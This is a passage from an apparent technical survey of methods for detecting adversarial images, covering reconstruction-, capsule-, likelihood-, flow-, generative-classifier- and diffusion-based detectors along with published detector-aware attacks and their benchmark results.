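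| Detector | Own classifier | One ordinary network | One robust network | Two ordinary networks | Two robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.768 | 0.712 | 0.573 | 0.599 | 0.509 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.604 | 0.708 | 0.484 |
| SID | 0.890 | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.771 | 0.548 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.715 | 0.876 | 0.665 |
| Amplitude reconstruction | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.726 | 0.922 | 0.655 |

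Amplitude reconstruction scored an average of 0.83 over all five settings, while the best baseline, SID, scored 0.72. The method is much better than the baselines on attacks from ordinary networks, but still weak on attacks from robust ones.

Reconstruction accounts for only part of the gain. When Gao and colleagues took the activations from the protected classifier, as the LID and Mahalanobis detectors do, pixel reconstruction averaged 0.77 and the frequency versions about 0.78. Switching to the other network raised the pixel average by about 0.03 and the frequency averages by about 0.05. LID and Mahalanobis distance might also have improved with a different network, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

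The autoencoders were also less effective against larger attacks. Reconstruction changed the predicted label of 64% of adversarial examples at a budget of 2/255, but only 39% at 8/255. It also changed the predicted label of 20% of unattacked images, so a label change alone would be a poor way to detect attacks.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), the most recent of these systems, uses a GAN but not reconstruction. It trains the discriminator to sort images into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, adversarial patches, functional attacks (which alter properties such as texture) and geometric attacks (such as rotation). AEGIS then makes ten randomly altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs a classifier on them. It records how often the label changes, how far the copies disagree with the majority label, how uncertain the predictions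 are, and how stable the features are at an early and a middle layer.

A final classifier turns these five numbers into an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each of the six categories. Its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{6}{\sum_i (e_i + 1)}.$$

$u$ is 1 when there is no evidence for any category and 0.1 when the evidence totals 54 units. An operator can send uncertain cases to a person, regardless of which category the system predicts.

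On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC was 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD, 0.910 for patches, 0.894 for functional attacks and 0.883 for geometric attacks. It was 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation or scaling, which the discriminator had not seen in training. In a separate ablation, the full system scored 0.921, compared with 0.875 without the discriminator and 0.858 with an ordinary softmax classifier in place of the final classifier.

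The softmax version is the only confidence-based alternative with a measured score. Boughdiri and colleagues compared AEGIS with LID, Mahalanobis distance and Defense-GAN only in a checklist of features, so their results don't show whether AEGIS detects more attacks than those methods. The description of the training is also hard to follow. The final classifier reportedly trained only on clean images, but it would then have had no examples of the five attack categories to learn from. The published algorithm also doesn't pass the discriminator's output to the final classifier, so it is unclear why removing the discriminator would lower the AUROC. The experiments didn't include an attack designed to evade AEGIS.

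## Reconstructing the input from the predicted class

A generative model conditioned on the predicted class can detect attacks that a general autoencoder misses because they stay on the data manifold. In the earlier example with all clean inputs on the line y = x, suppose class A runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and class B from (4, 4) to (6, 6). An attack moves (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.3), and the classifier now predicts B. The closest reconstruction a perfect model of class B can produce is (4, 4), which is 3.8 away.

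Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a detector on this idea, and Qin and colleagues extended it a year later. When Frosst and colleagues altered a 6 and a 9 so that their network labelled both as 1, the reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the inputs did. Models of a class are imperfect, though, and other attacked digits were reconstructed as shapes that resembled no digit. The detector can still detect these attacks, because such reconstructions are also far from the input.

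Other generative models can serve the same purpose. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) uses a variational autoencoder that takes the image and its predicted label as input.

### Capsules and two convolutional versions

Frosst and colleagues used a capsule network because it already included a suitable decoder. A capsule outputs a short vector instead of the single number that a unit in an ordinary network outputs. The vector's length indicates how likely it is that something is present, and its direction describes how it looks, such as the slant of a digit. For MNIST, the last layer has one 16-number capsule for each of the ten digits. Each capsule in the layer below predicts what these ten should contain, and dynamic routing repeatedly gives more weight to the predictions that agree. The capsule with the longest vector in the last layer determines the label.

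The detector then works as follows:

1. Keep the 16 numbers of the winning capsule and set the other 144 to zero.
2. Feed all 160 numbers to a decoder, a small network with two hidden layers that outputs an image.
3. Measure the ℓ2 distance between this image and the input.
4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds the 95th percentile for clean validation images.

During training, the decoder receives the capsule of the correct class, so it learns to draw a 7, for example, only from the values in the capsule for 7. The defender needs no adversarial examples and no second classifier.

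To test whether the benefit came from the capsules or from the label, Qin and colleagues built two convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. The class-conditional version divides the last hidden layer into one group of units per class, uses the sum of each group as that class's logit, and passes only the predicted class's group to the decoder. The unconditional version passes the whole layer. All three models had similar error rates on clean images, about 0.6% on MNIST, 9.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 10% on SVHN.

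### Results on fixed attacks

The table gives the undetected rate for targeted attacks at a 5% false positive rate, followed by the share of attempts that fooled the classifier. All figures are percentages. The ℓ∞ budget for PGD was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, class-conditional | Convolutional, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
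| MNIST, PGD | 0 of 86 | 0 of 95 | 0 of 100 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 2 of 99 | 8 of 89 | 47 of 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 10 of 55 | 28 of 89 | 19 of 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 26 of 100 | 37 of 87 | 81 of 99 |
| SVHN, PGD | 46 of 84 | 90 of 99 | 86 of 100 |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 90 of 100 | 93 of 99 | 94 of 100 |

The zeros for PGD on MNIST are little evidence about class conditioning, since the unconditional network also scored zero. With a budget of 0.3, PGD can change an MNIST image by up to 8.4 in ℓ2 distance. The result looks like a digit covered in grey static, which a decoder trained on clean digits can't reproduce whatever label it has. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes much smaller changes, and its undetected rate falls from 47% with the unconditional convolutional network to 8% with the conditional one, though conditioning makes almost no difference on SVHN.

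The capsule network has the lowest rate in every row, partly because PGD fools it less often. On Fashion-MNIST, 18% of the PGD examples that fooled the capsule network went undetected (10 of 55), about the same share as for the unconditional network (19 of 98). When any wrong label counted as success, the capsule network did worst of the three on that dataset, with 51% undetected under PGD, compared with 24% and 34% for the other two networks.

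Qin and colleagues also tried the detector on MNIST digits with harmless corruptions such as fog, blur and stray lines. Low contrast made the capsule network mislabel 92% of the digits, and the detector flagged every mislabelled one. The two convolutional networks mislabelled 33% and 49% of the low-contrast digits without flagging them. These figures leave out false alarms, meaning any corrupted digits that a model labelled correctly but flagged anyway.

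### The reconstruction-aware attack

Frosst and colleagues had already attacked their own detector, and Qin and colleagues made the attack stronger. Each step has two stages. With $\delta$ for the change to the image, $\alpha$ for the step size, $v$ for the winning capsule and $r(v)$ for the reconstruction, the untargeted version is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y)\big),$$

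$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta \|r(v) - (x+\delta)\|_2\big).$$

The first stage pushes the image away from its true class, or towards the chosen class in a targeted attack. The second makes the image easier to rebuild under its new label. Both stages keep every pixel within the budget $\epsilon$. The weight $\beta$ balances the two stages. Qin and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and dataset to maximize the number of undetected examples. Combining the two goals in a single loss gave a weaker attack.

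| Dataset, targeted attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, class-conditional | Convolutional, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.7 of 50.7 | 68.1 of 98.6 | 71.2 of 95.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29.8 of 53.7 | 72.0 of 78.1 | 88.4 of 94.6 |
| SVHN | 79.2 of 82.0 | 97.9 of 99.0 | 99.3 of 99.5 |

(For the class-conditional network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper also prints 84.4 of 89.8. That pair matches its result for a different, untargeted attack, so it is probably a copying error.)

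On MNIST, attacks that also tried to evade the detector fooled the capsule network in 51% of attempts, down from 86%. The capsule detector caught only a third of these successful attacks, and about 3% on SVHN. The convolutional detectors caught between 25% and 31% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 1% or less on SVHN. On these two datasets, the capsule network therefore has a lower undetected rate mostly because its classifier is harder to fool and only slightly because its detector is better. Fashion-MNIST is the exception, since the capsule detector caught 44% of successful attacks there, compared with 7% or 8% for the two convolutional detectors.

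An attacker without the model's parameters did much worse. On MNIST, targeted attacks made with a substitute network fooled the classifier and evaded its detector in 1.0% of attempts against the capsule network, 11.0% against the class-conditional convolutional network and 4.8% against the unconditional one.

### Why pixel distance fails on complex images

Qin and colleagues blamed the poor SVHN results on the ℓ2 distance, which their method uses to measure visual similarity both in training the decoder and in detecting adversarial images. In an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel flips every pixel between 0 and 1. For a 32 by 32 greyscale image, this shift produces an ℓ2 distance of 32, though a person would hardly notice it. An attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 produces a distance of about 1. Fine textures such as fur, leaves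 and brickwork cause this problem, while digits on a plain background rarely do.

The decoder also has to rebuild the whole image from a description of one class. An ImageNet photograph of a dog may include a sofa, a window and a child, which the "dog" capsule need not describe. Qin and colleagues called trying to reconstruct such images this way misguided.

The first version of the paper lists CIFAR-10 among the datasets on which pixel distance fails. The later version lists only ImageNet and a dataset of scenes, and it includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a deeper decoder and a capsule network that was 92.2% accurate on clean images. In that experiment, fewer reconstruction-aware attacks went undetected when the image was reconstructed from the winning capsule than when it was reconstructed from all the capsules.

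Later detectors replaced the pixel distance. ContraNet, which *MixDefense* (2021) describes, rebuilds the image from its predicted label and compares it with the input using a similarity measure learned by a separate network. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) rebuilds the image with a diffusion model and compares deep features. Guiding the model with the predicted label worked better than giving it no label, but the task was to detect images from unfamiliar datasets, not attacks.

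### What the undetected images look like

Qin and colleagues then counted how often the reconstruction-aware attack could turn each Fashion-MNIST class into each other class. Against the capsule network, success depended on how alike the two classes look. Most attempts on ankle boots failed, and the successful ones turned them into sandals or sneakers. Shirts were easier to turn into T-shirts, pullovers, dresses or coats. The convolutional networks showed no such pattern, so an attacker could turn a bag into a sweater about as readily as a shirt into a T-shirt.

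The undetected images had often changed visibly. In a random sample of house numbers that the attack had pushed towards 0, many of those that fooled the capsule network looked like a 0, while those that fooled the convolutional networks mostly still looked like the original digit. This makes some sense, because the second stage of the attack rewards any change that brings the image closer to the decoder's reconstruction of a 0. If the decoder can produce only 0s from that capsule, the easiest way to reduce the reconstruction error is to add part of a 0 to the image.

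A person would no longer give such an image its original label, so by definition it is not an adversarial example, and Qin and colleagues argued that a detector is right not to flag it. If so, the undetected rates in the second table are too high. However, Qin and colleagues did not report how many images had changed in this way, and they acknowledged in the first version of the paper that some undetected images were ordinary adversarial examples.

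### Deflecting attacks

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this effect their goal. They call an attack "deflected" if the altered image looks to a person like the attacker's target class. Their network adds background capsules, which go to the decoder along with the winning class capsule, so the class capsule no longer has to describe the whole scene. The detector flags an image if any of three rules applies:

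- The reconstruction error from the winning capsule exceeds a threshold, as before.
- Some losing capsule gives a smaller error than the winning one. If a 4 has become a "3" only in the classifier's output, the capsule for 4 may still rebuild it better.
- The classifier gives the reconstruction a different label from the input. In one of their examples, the attacked 4 gets the label 3, but its reconstruction gets the label 4.

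The third rule is unusable with an ordinary capsule network, because it flags 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss during training,

$$\ell_{\text{cyc}} = L\big(f(r(v_{f(x)})),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $v_{f(x)}$ the winning capsule. It penalises the network whenever the reconstruction would get a different label from the input, which also pushes the reconstructions to look more typical of their class. Only the first rule has an adjustable threshold, so a defender who needs very few false alarms can't remove those that the other two rules cause.

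To attack all three rules, the second stage of each step now minimises

$$\alpha_1 E_{\text{win}} - \alpha_2 \bar{E}_{\text{lose}} + \alpha_3\, \ell_{\text{cyc}},$$

where $E_{\text{win}}$ is the winning capsule's error and $\bar{E}_{\text{lose}}$ the average error of the losing ones. The attack worked best with weights of 1, 0 and 20.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD and a false positive rate of 5%, the undetected rate was 4.6% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 28.9% for the detector-aware attack. The noise test from *The Odds are Odd* had rates of 0.1% and 97.8%, so the new detector was worse against the fixed attack but far better against the detector-aware one. Much of that improvement again comes from the classifier, which the detector-aware attack fooled in only 46.8% of attempts. About three fifths of those successful attacks went undetected.

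Two things suggest that a better attack would do more damage. First, the weight of 0 means that the attack did not try to evade the second rule. Qin and colleagues also tested an attack that did, by raising the average error of all the losing capsules. This hurt the attack, but an attacker only needs the lowest of those errors to be slightly higher than the winner's. Second, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no limit on the size of its changes, fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier only 78% of the time, while the elastic-net attack always succeeded. When an unlimited attack fails, it has usually got stuck, which suggests that the network's gradients are hard to follow. However, Qin and colleagues checked that their attack stopped improving after about 200 steps and always succeeded once the budget exceeded 50/255.

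### The human study

To measure deflection, Qin and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label SVHN images as digits from 0 to 9. The workers saw clean images, attacks that had fooled the capsule network without being detected, and attacks that had fooled an ordinary convolutional network. Both kinds of attack used perturbations of at most 16/255. Five workers labelled each of the 1,500 images.

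People gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network and 14.3% of the successful black-box attacks on the convolutional network. Under the strict test described in the paper's conclusion, an image counts only if all five people chose the target class. Elsewhere, the paper describes the percentages as shares of the images on which people agreed. If that description is correct, the 69.7% leaves out the images that people found ambiguous.

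The difference between the two networks is large enough to show that deflection happens, but the 69.7% figure is for black-box attacks, the more favourable case. Qin and colleagues made these attacks on a substitute network and then transferred them, and only 37% of the detector-aware ones fooled the SVHN classifier. An image that fools both the substitute and the classifier and passes three checks is more likely to have really become another digit. White-box attacks, which succeed more often, were deflected less often. Even among black-box attacks, about 30% of the undetected images did not get the target label.

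The claim is weaker still for photographs. A small perturbation can turn a blurry 6 into a 0 much more easily than it can turn a ship into a frog. Qin and colleagues concede that attacked CIFAR-10 images don't reliably resemble the target class, although they are harder to identify than clean ones. Their CIFAR-10 examples of deflection are one chosen image per class, attacked with a perturbation budget of 25/255, three times the budget in the detection tests.

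Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) report a similar effect for ContraNet in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, where attacks that get past the detector gradually come to resemble the target class. Deflection may therefore be a general result of comparing an image with a reconstruction of its predicted class, rather than one specific to capsules.

A deflected image can still do harm. If an attacker changes a 1 to a 7 in the scan of a cheque, and the bank's software and staff both read 7, the classifier has made no mistake, but the bank pays the wrong amount. Deflection helps when someone can compare the image with the original object, or when the attacker needs the change to go unnoticed. When nobody looks at the images, the attacker gets the desired label whether or not the image is deflected, so the plain undetected rate is the better measure of risk.

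### Later attacks on capsule networks

Capsule networks are favored largely because they are said to be harder to fool, a claim other researchers soon questioned. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested four attacks on several datasets and found capsule networks as easy to fool as convolutional ones. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested other kinds of robustness, such as robustness to rotated or overlapping digits, and found that dynamic routing could reduce it.

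Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing hides the gradients an attacker needs. Their attack skips routing and averages the lower capsules' votes for each class, uses the length of the average vector as the class's score, and runs PGD on that score. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 17.3%, while the vote attack reduced it to 4.8%.

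They then combined the vote attack with Qin and colleagues' second stage, using the original detector with its single threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. These attacks were untargeted.

| Dataset | Undetected, ordinary detector-aware PGD | Undetected, with the vote attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 96.8% |

The gain came from fooling the classifier more often. On MNIST, the success rate rose from 77.2% to 93.4%, while the share of successful attacks that escaped detection barely changed. On Fashion-MNIST, conditioning on the predicted class still helped, but using capsules did not. The capsule network's 86.1% was worse than the 81.2% that Gu and colleagues measured for the class-conditional convolutional network, but better than the unconditional network's 92.1%.

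Even the ordinary attack in the first column had a higher undetected rate on MNIST than Qin and colleagues' own untargeted version, which went undetected 37.9% of the time. The settings may have differed, but if Gu and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 or less, Qin and colleagues' test understated the risk. Gu and colleagues also found that some of the SVHN images that escaped detection had turned into the target digit, while others had not, especially those with large digits or thin strokes.

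Gu and colleagues did not attack the three-rule detector, and no other team seems to have published an attack on it, so the 28.9% undetected rate comes only from its designers' own test. The vote attack might not weaken the SVHN model's defences much, because that network uses only one round of routing, which leaves the attack little to skip. An attack that properly targeted the second rule would be a more informative test.

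## Detectors based on likelihood, diffusion models and regenerated images

Some generative models assign each image a likelihood, which is its probability (or probability density) under the model. A detector can flag images with low likelihood without reconstructing them.

### Likelihood and typicality

Song, Kim and colleagues (2018) built such a test in *PixelDefend*. They used PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual values produces the likelihood of the whole image:

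$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The result is extremely small. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image each have a probability of 1/8, the likelihood is $2^{-9216}$. Song and colleagues therefore used only the image's rank among $N$ clean training images:

$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{training images with likelihood no higher than } p(x)\}}{N + 1}.$$

If 4 of 999 training images score lower than the input, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A detector set to a 5% false positive rate flags this image, while one set to 0.1% accepts it. Like the permutation test, this method assumes that a new clean image is equally likely to have any rank. Training images don't quite satisfy this assumption because a model tends to give them higher likelihoods than new images, which causes extra false alarms. Using held-out images for the ranking avoids this problem.

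Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples mostly had low likelihoods, whichever attack produced them. However, the test never flags an image for having a high likelihood, even though such an image isn't guaranteed to be natural. In a plain grey square, each value is easy to predict from its neighbours. If the probabilities average 1/2, instead of 1/8 as in the photograph, the likelihood is $2^{-3072}$, which is far higher than the photograph's. An attacker could in principle smooth part of an image to offset the drop in likelihood caused by the static that an attack adds elsewhere.

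The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but the squares of a random sample's $d$ coordinates average about 1, so its distance from the centre is almost always close to $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the centre. This shell is called the typical set.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues) uses this idea with a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a generative model that converts an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ with the same number of coordinates, $d$, and can convert it back. Training makes the vectors for clean images follow a standard Gaussian. The simplest typicality test flags an image if $\|z\|$ is far from $\sqrt{d}$.

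That test reduces the whole vector to its length. In five dimensions, the vector $(\sqrt{5}, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has the typical length, although its first coordinate is unusually large. Osada and colleagues found a similar problem with Carlini–Wagner examples. When they split the 3,072 coordinates into two groups, each group's length differed from its usual value, but the differences cancelled out in the length of the whole vector.

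They therefore measured reconstruction error as well. A flow should in theory recover its input exactly, but computers round numbers, and the flow can magnify the rounding errors:

$$\|x - f^{-1}(f(x))\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(f^{-1})\,\|\delta_z\| + \|\delta_x\|.$$

Here $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ are the numerical errors in the two directions, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f^{-1})$ is the most that the inverse can stretch a small difference near that point. Osada and colleagues expected this stretching to be greatest just off the data manifold, where the density changes abruptly. The inequality only gives an upper limit on the error, so the evidence that the error is large there comes from their experiments.

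Their full method shifts $z$ before converting it back, and shifts it further if its length is unusual:

$$\xi(z) = -\mathrm{sgn}\big(\|z\| - \sqrt{d}\big)\left(\frac{\|z\| - \sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^2, \qquad R_\xi(x) = \left\| x - f^{-1}\!\left(z + \lambda\,\xi(z)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)\right\|.$$

On CIFAR-10, with $\lambda = 50$, a vector of length 56 moves by 0.005. The vectors of PGD examples with a budget of 8/256 had a median length of 63.9, and a vector of that length moves by 1.16, so the rebuilt image differs much more from the input.

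The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for fixed attacks. The complexity-corrected likelihood adjusts for the fact that simple images are easier to predict.

| Detector | PGD, 2/256 | PGD, 8/256 | Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | Carlini–Wagner, confidence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity-corrected likelihood | 0.607 | 0.988 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| Typicality (length of $z$) | 0.752 | 0.990 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
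| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.507 | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.909 | 0.725 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| Flow's reconstruction error | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Flow's error with typicality penalty | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.952 |

Likelihood and typicality detected the larger PGD attack but did little better than chance on Carlini–Wagner. The flow's reconstruction error detected all four attacks. The penalty helped most against the larger PGD attack and slightly reduced AUROC on the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack, where lengths were normal. On Tiny ImageNet, the full method scored 0.924 to 1.000, while feature squeezing fell to 0.169 to 0.822. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the full method scored 0.942 to 0.967, but the penalty made little difference.

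Part of the score comes from rounding errors, so a defender who changes the numerical precision or hardware should probably set the threshold again. Osada and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that their method would struggle with adversarial examples that lie on the manifold and are typical in the flow's vector space.

### Deep Bayes: one model to classify and detect

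A separate generative model may learn a different picture of the data from the classifier's, which leaves room for images that fool one without looking odd to the other. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to remove that gap by using one model for both tasks. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is for each class and then applies Bayes' rule:

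$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose an attacker wants a generative classifier to label an image of a cat as a dog. The altered image must be more probable together with the label "dog" than with "cat". To avoid detection, it must also be about as probable as an ordinary image of a dog. If the model were perfect, any image that met both conditions would look like a dog.

Li and colleagues' deep Bayes classifier uses a variational autoencoder to estimate these probabilities. For each class $c$, it draws $K = 10$ codes $z_k$ from an encoder $q$ that receives the image and the label $y_c$. It then computes

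$$\ell_c(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x, z_k, y_c)}{q(z_k \mid x, y_c)}\right).$$

This estimates $\log p(x, y_c)$ and serves as the logit for class $c$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the encoder sampling some codes more often than others.

They proposed three rules for rejecting an input:

- The marginal rule rejects an image if $-\log p(x)$ is too high, meaning that it is improbable under every class.
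- The logit rule rejects an image if $-\log p(x, \hat{y})$ is too high for the predicted class $\hat{y}$.
- The divergence rule compares the output probabilities with the average for clean images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if they differ too much. It works with any classifier.

Each threshold is the average score on clean training images plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Li and colleagues chose the multiple to give a 5% false positive rate.

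The generative classifiers were generally harder to fool with fixed attacks than the other classifiers in the study. On MNIST, the marginal and logit rules detected PGD and FGSM examples once the budget reached 0.3, and the divergence rule detected more than 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples. Some Carlini–Wagner examples had become ambiguous, such as a 4 that looked partly like a 9.

Photographs were harder for generative classifiers. Two of the fully generative ones were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Li and colleagues used a simpler task with only airplanes and frogs. Even on this task, the marginal and logit rules missed attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they gave the generative classifier features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, instead of pixels. This raised accuracy to about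 90%, but the classifier now estimated the probability of those features rather than of the image.

Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together. They concluded that an attacker could not fool both, because attacks that evaded the detector fooled the classifier less often. Their MNIST results for the logit rule, at a budget of 0.2, don't support this conclusion. The last column is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier multiplied by the share of those that the detector missed.

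| Weight on evading the detector | Classifier accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

At the best of these weights, the undetected rate was almost four times as high as when the attack ignored the detector. On airplanes and frogs, classifier accuracy under the joint attack was about 60% for one version and 30% for another, and the logit rule detected only about 6% and 1% of attacks, respectively. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" in the model, a region near the manifold where the model wrongly assigned high probability.

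### How the deep Bayes classifier broke

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the published models in 2020 with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for longer and drawing more random codes achieved little, so they tried random noise. After a few thousand attempts per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. This worked because the classifier was random. It drew only ten codes per class, and its scores varied enough that it mislabelled an unaltered image between 5% and 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore send the same image repeatedly. At an error rate of 5% per attempt, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

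Tramèr and colleagues then examined which part of the score decided the label. In the implementation, each class's score combined four terms: the error in rebuilding the image, the error in predicting the label from the latent code, and two terms for how probable the latent code was. Only the label error varied much between classes. The model's classification therefore depended mainly on an ordinary prediction of the label from the latent code, and the terms that described the image itself had little effect.

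They ran PGD on the label error alone, using 100 codes instead of 10 to average out the randomness. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the divergence rule caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples.

Adding the divergence directly to the attack's objective was slow and did not work. Matching the decoded label scores to those of a clean image from another class worked much better, with a 99% success rate against the CIFAR-10 classifier and detector together. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed a simpler route. Everything the CIFAR-10 model computes depends on the VGG features $\Phi(x)$, so they chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

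$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack always succeeded. It resembles the logit matching that broke *The Odds are Odd*, but it works at an earlier layer. A close match should also defeat the marginal and logit rules, because they use the same features.

On MNIST, each adversarial example succeeded 90% of the time, and the failures came from the model's randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random codes, the success rate was 100%. They attacked only the divergence rule on MNIST because it had performed best, so the result does not show how well the other two rules would do on pixels. They also left open whether the same methods work on other generative classifiers.

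### One detector for each class

Instead of modelling whole images, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, trained one binary detector per class. Detector $k$ learns to accept clean images of class $k$ and reject images of every other class, even after an attacker has altered them to look like class $k$. Its output $d_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(d_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(d_k(x), 1\big)\Big].$$

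The first term runs PGD against the detector itself, so detector-aware attacks are part of the training. The second term uses only clean images.

Yin and colleagues interpreted the detector's logit $h_k(x)$ as a log density with an unknown constant:

$$p(x \mid k) = \frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{Z_k}.$$

The constant $Z_k$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but computing it would require summing $e^{h_k(x)}$ over every possible image. Yin and colleagues assumed that all classes have the same constant, so they could compare the logits directly. This probabilistic interpretation is fairly loose, because a binary classifier normally learns how much more common an input is in one group than in the other. $h_k$ should therefore depend on the altered images used in training as well as on the images of class $k$.

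The detectors can work in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier predicts a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. In the generative version, the system labels the input with the class that has the highest $h_k$, but rejects the input if that value is too low.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the first two detectors had AUROC values of about 0.92 and 0.95 against attacks aimed at them. Increasing the attack from 20 to 500 steps barely changed these values. Attacks on the generative version also tended to add visible features of the target class, similar to the deflection seen with capsule networks. An attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.5 to get every altered image past this version at a false positive rate of 5%, versus 1.1 for the best earlier detector in the comparison.

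Yin and colleagues' attacks on the full systems used a flawed objective. For example, once an attack had made the integrated system's classifier label a cat as a dog, it raised the highest detector score for any class except "cat". It might use its allowed perturbation to raise the "truck" detector's score, even though only the "dog" detector could accept the image. Against the generative version, the attack could raise every detector's score by the same amount, which would leave the label unchanged.

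Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing a target class first. For the integrated system, if the target was "dog", they raised the classifier's "dog" score slightly above the others, then used the remaining steps on the "dog" detector. They ran the attack for 100 steps on each wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the system handles correctly) fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated system and from 55% to 37% for the generative one.

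Unlike the deep Bayes classifier, these detectors did not fail completely. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times reduced accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Adversarial training probably explains the difference, since the deep Bayes classifier also modelled classes but was not trained this way. The remaining accuracy of 37% was still below what Tramèr and colleagues expected from an ordinary classifier trained on PGD examples, which cannot reject inputs. They suggested also training each class's detector on altered images of that class, because Yin and colleagues' method used only clean ones.

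### Diffusion models and the score

The unknown constant $Z_k$ disappears if a detector uses the slope of the log density instead of its value. This slope is called the score:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The score gives the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable, and how quickly. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the score is $-x$. It is $-0.5$ at $x = 0.5$ and $-3$ at $x = 3$, so it points towards the mean at both points and has a larger magnitude at the one farther away.

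A diffusion model learns scores as a by-product of learning to remove noise. At noise level $t$, the noisy image is $x_t = a_t x + \sigma_t n$, where $n$ is random noise, $a_t$ shrinks the original image and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the noise. If the network's estimate of the noise is $\hat{n}(x_t, t)$, then

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat{n}(x_t, t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

An attack that pushes an image off the manifold should make the score larger. One noise level may give a poor estimate, because too little noise leaves the image in a region where the network has had little practice, and too much noise hides the attack. Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed the expected perturbation score, which averages the score over several noise levels:

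$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)\big].$$

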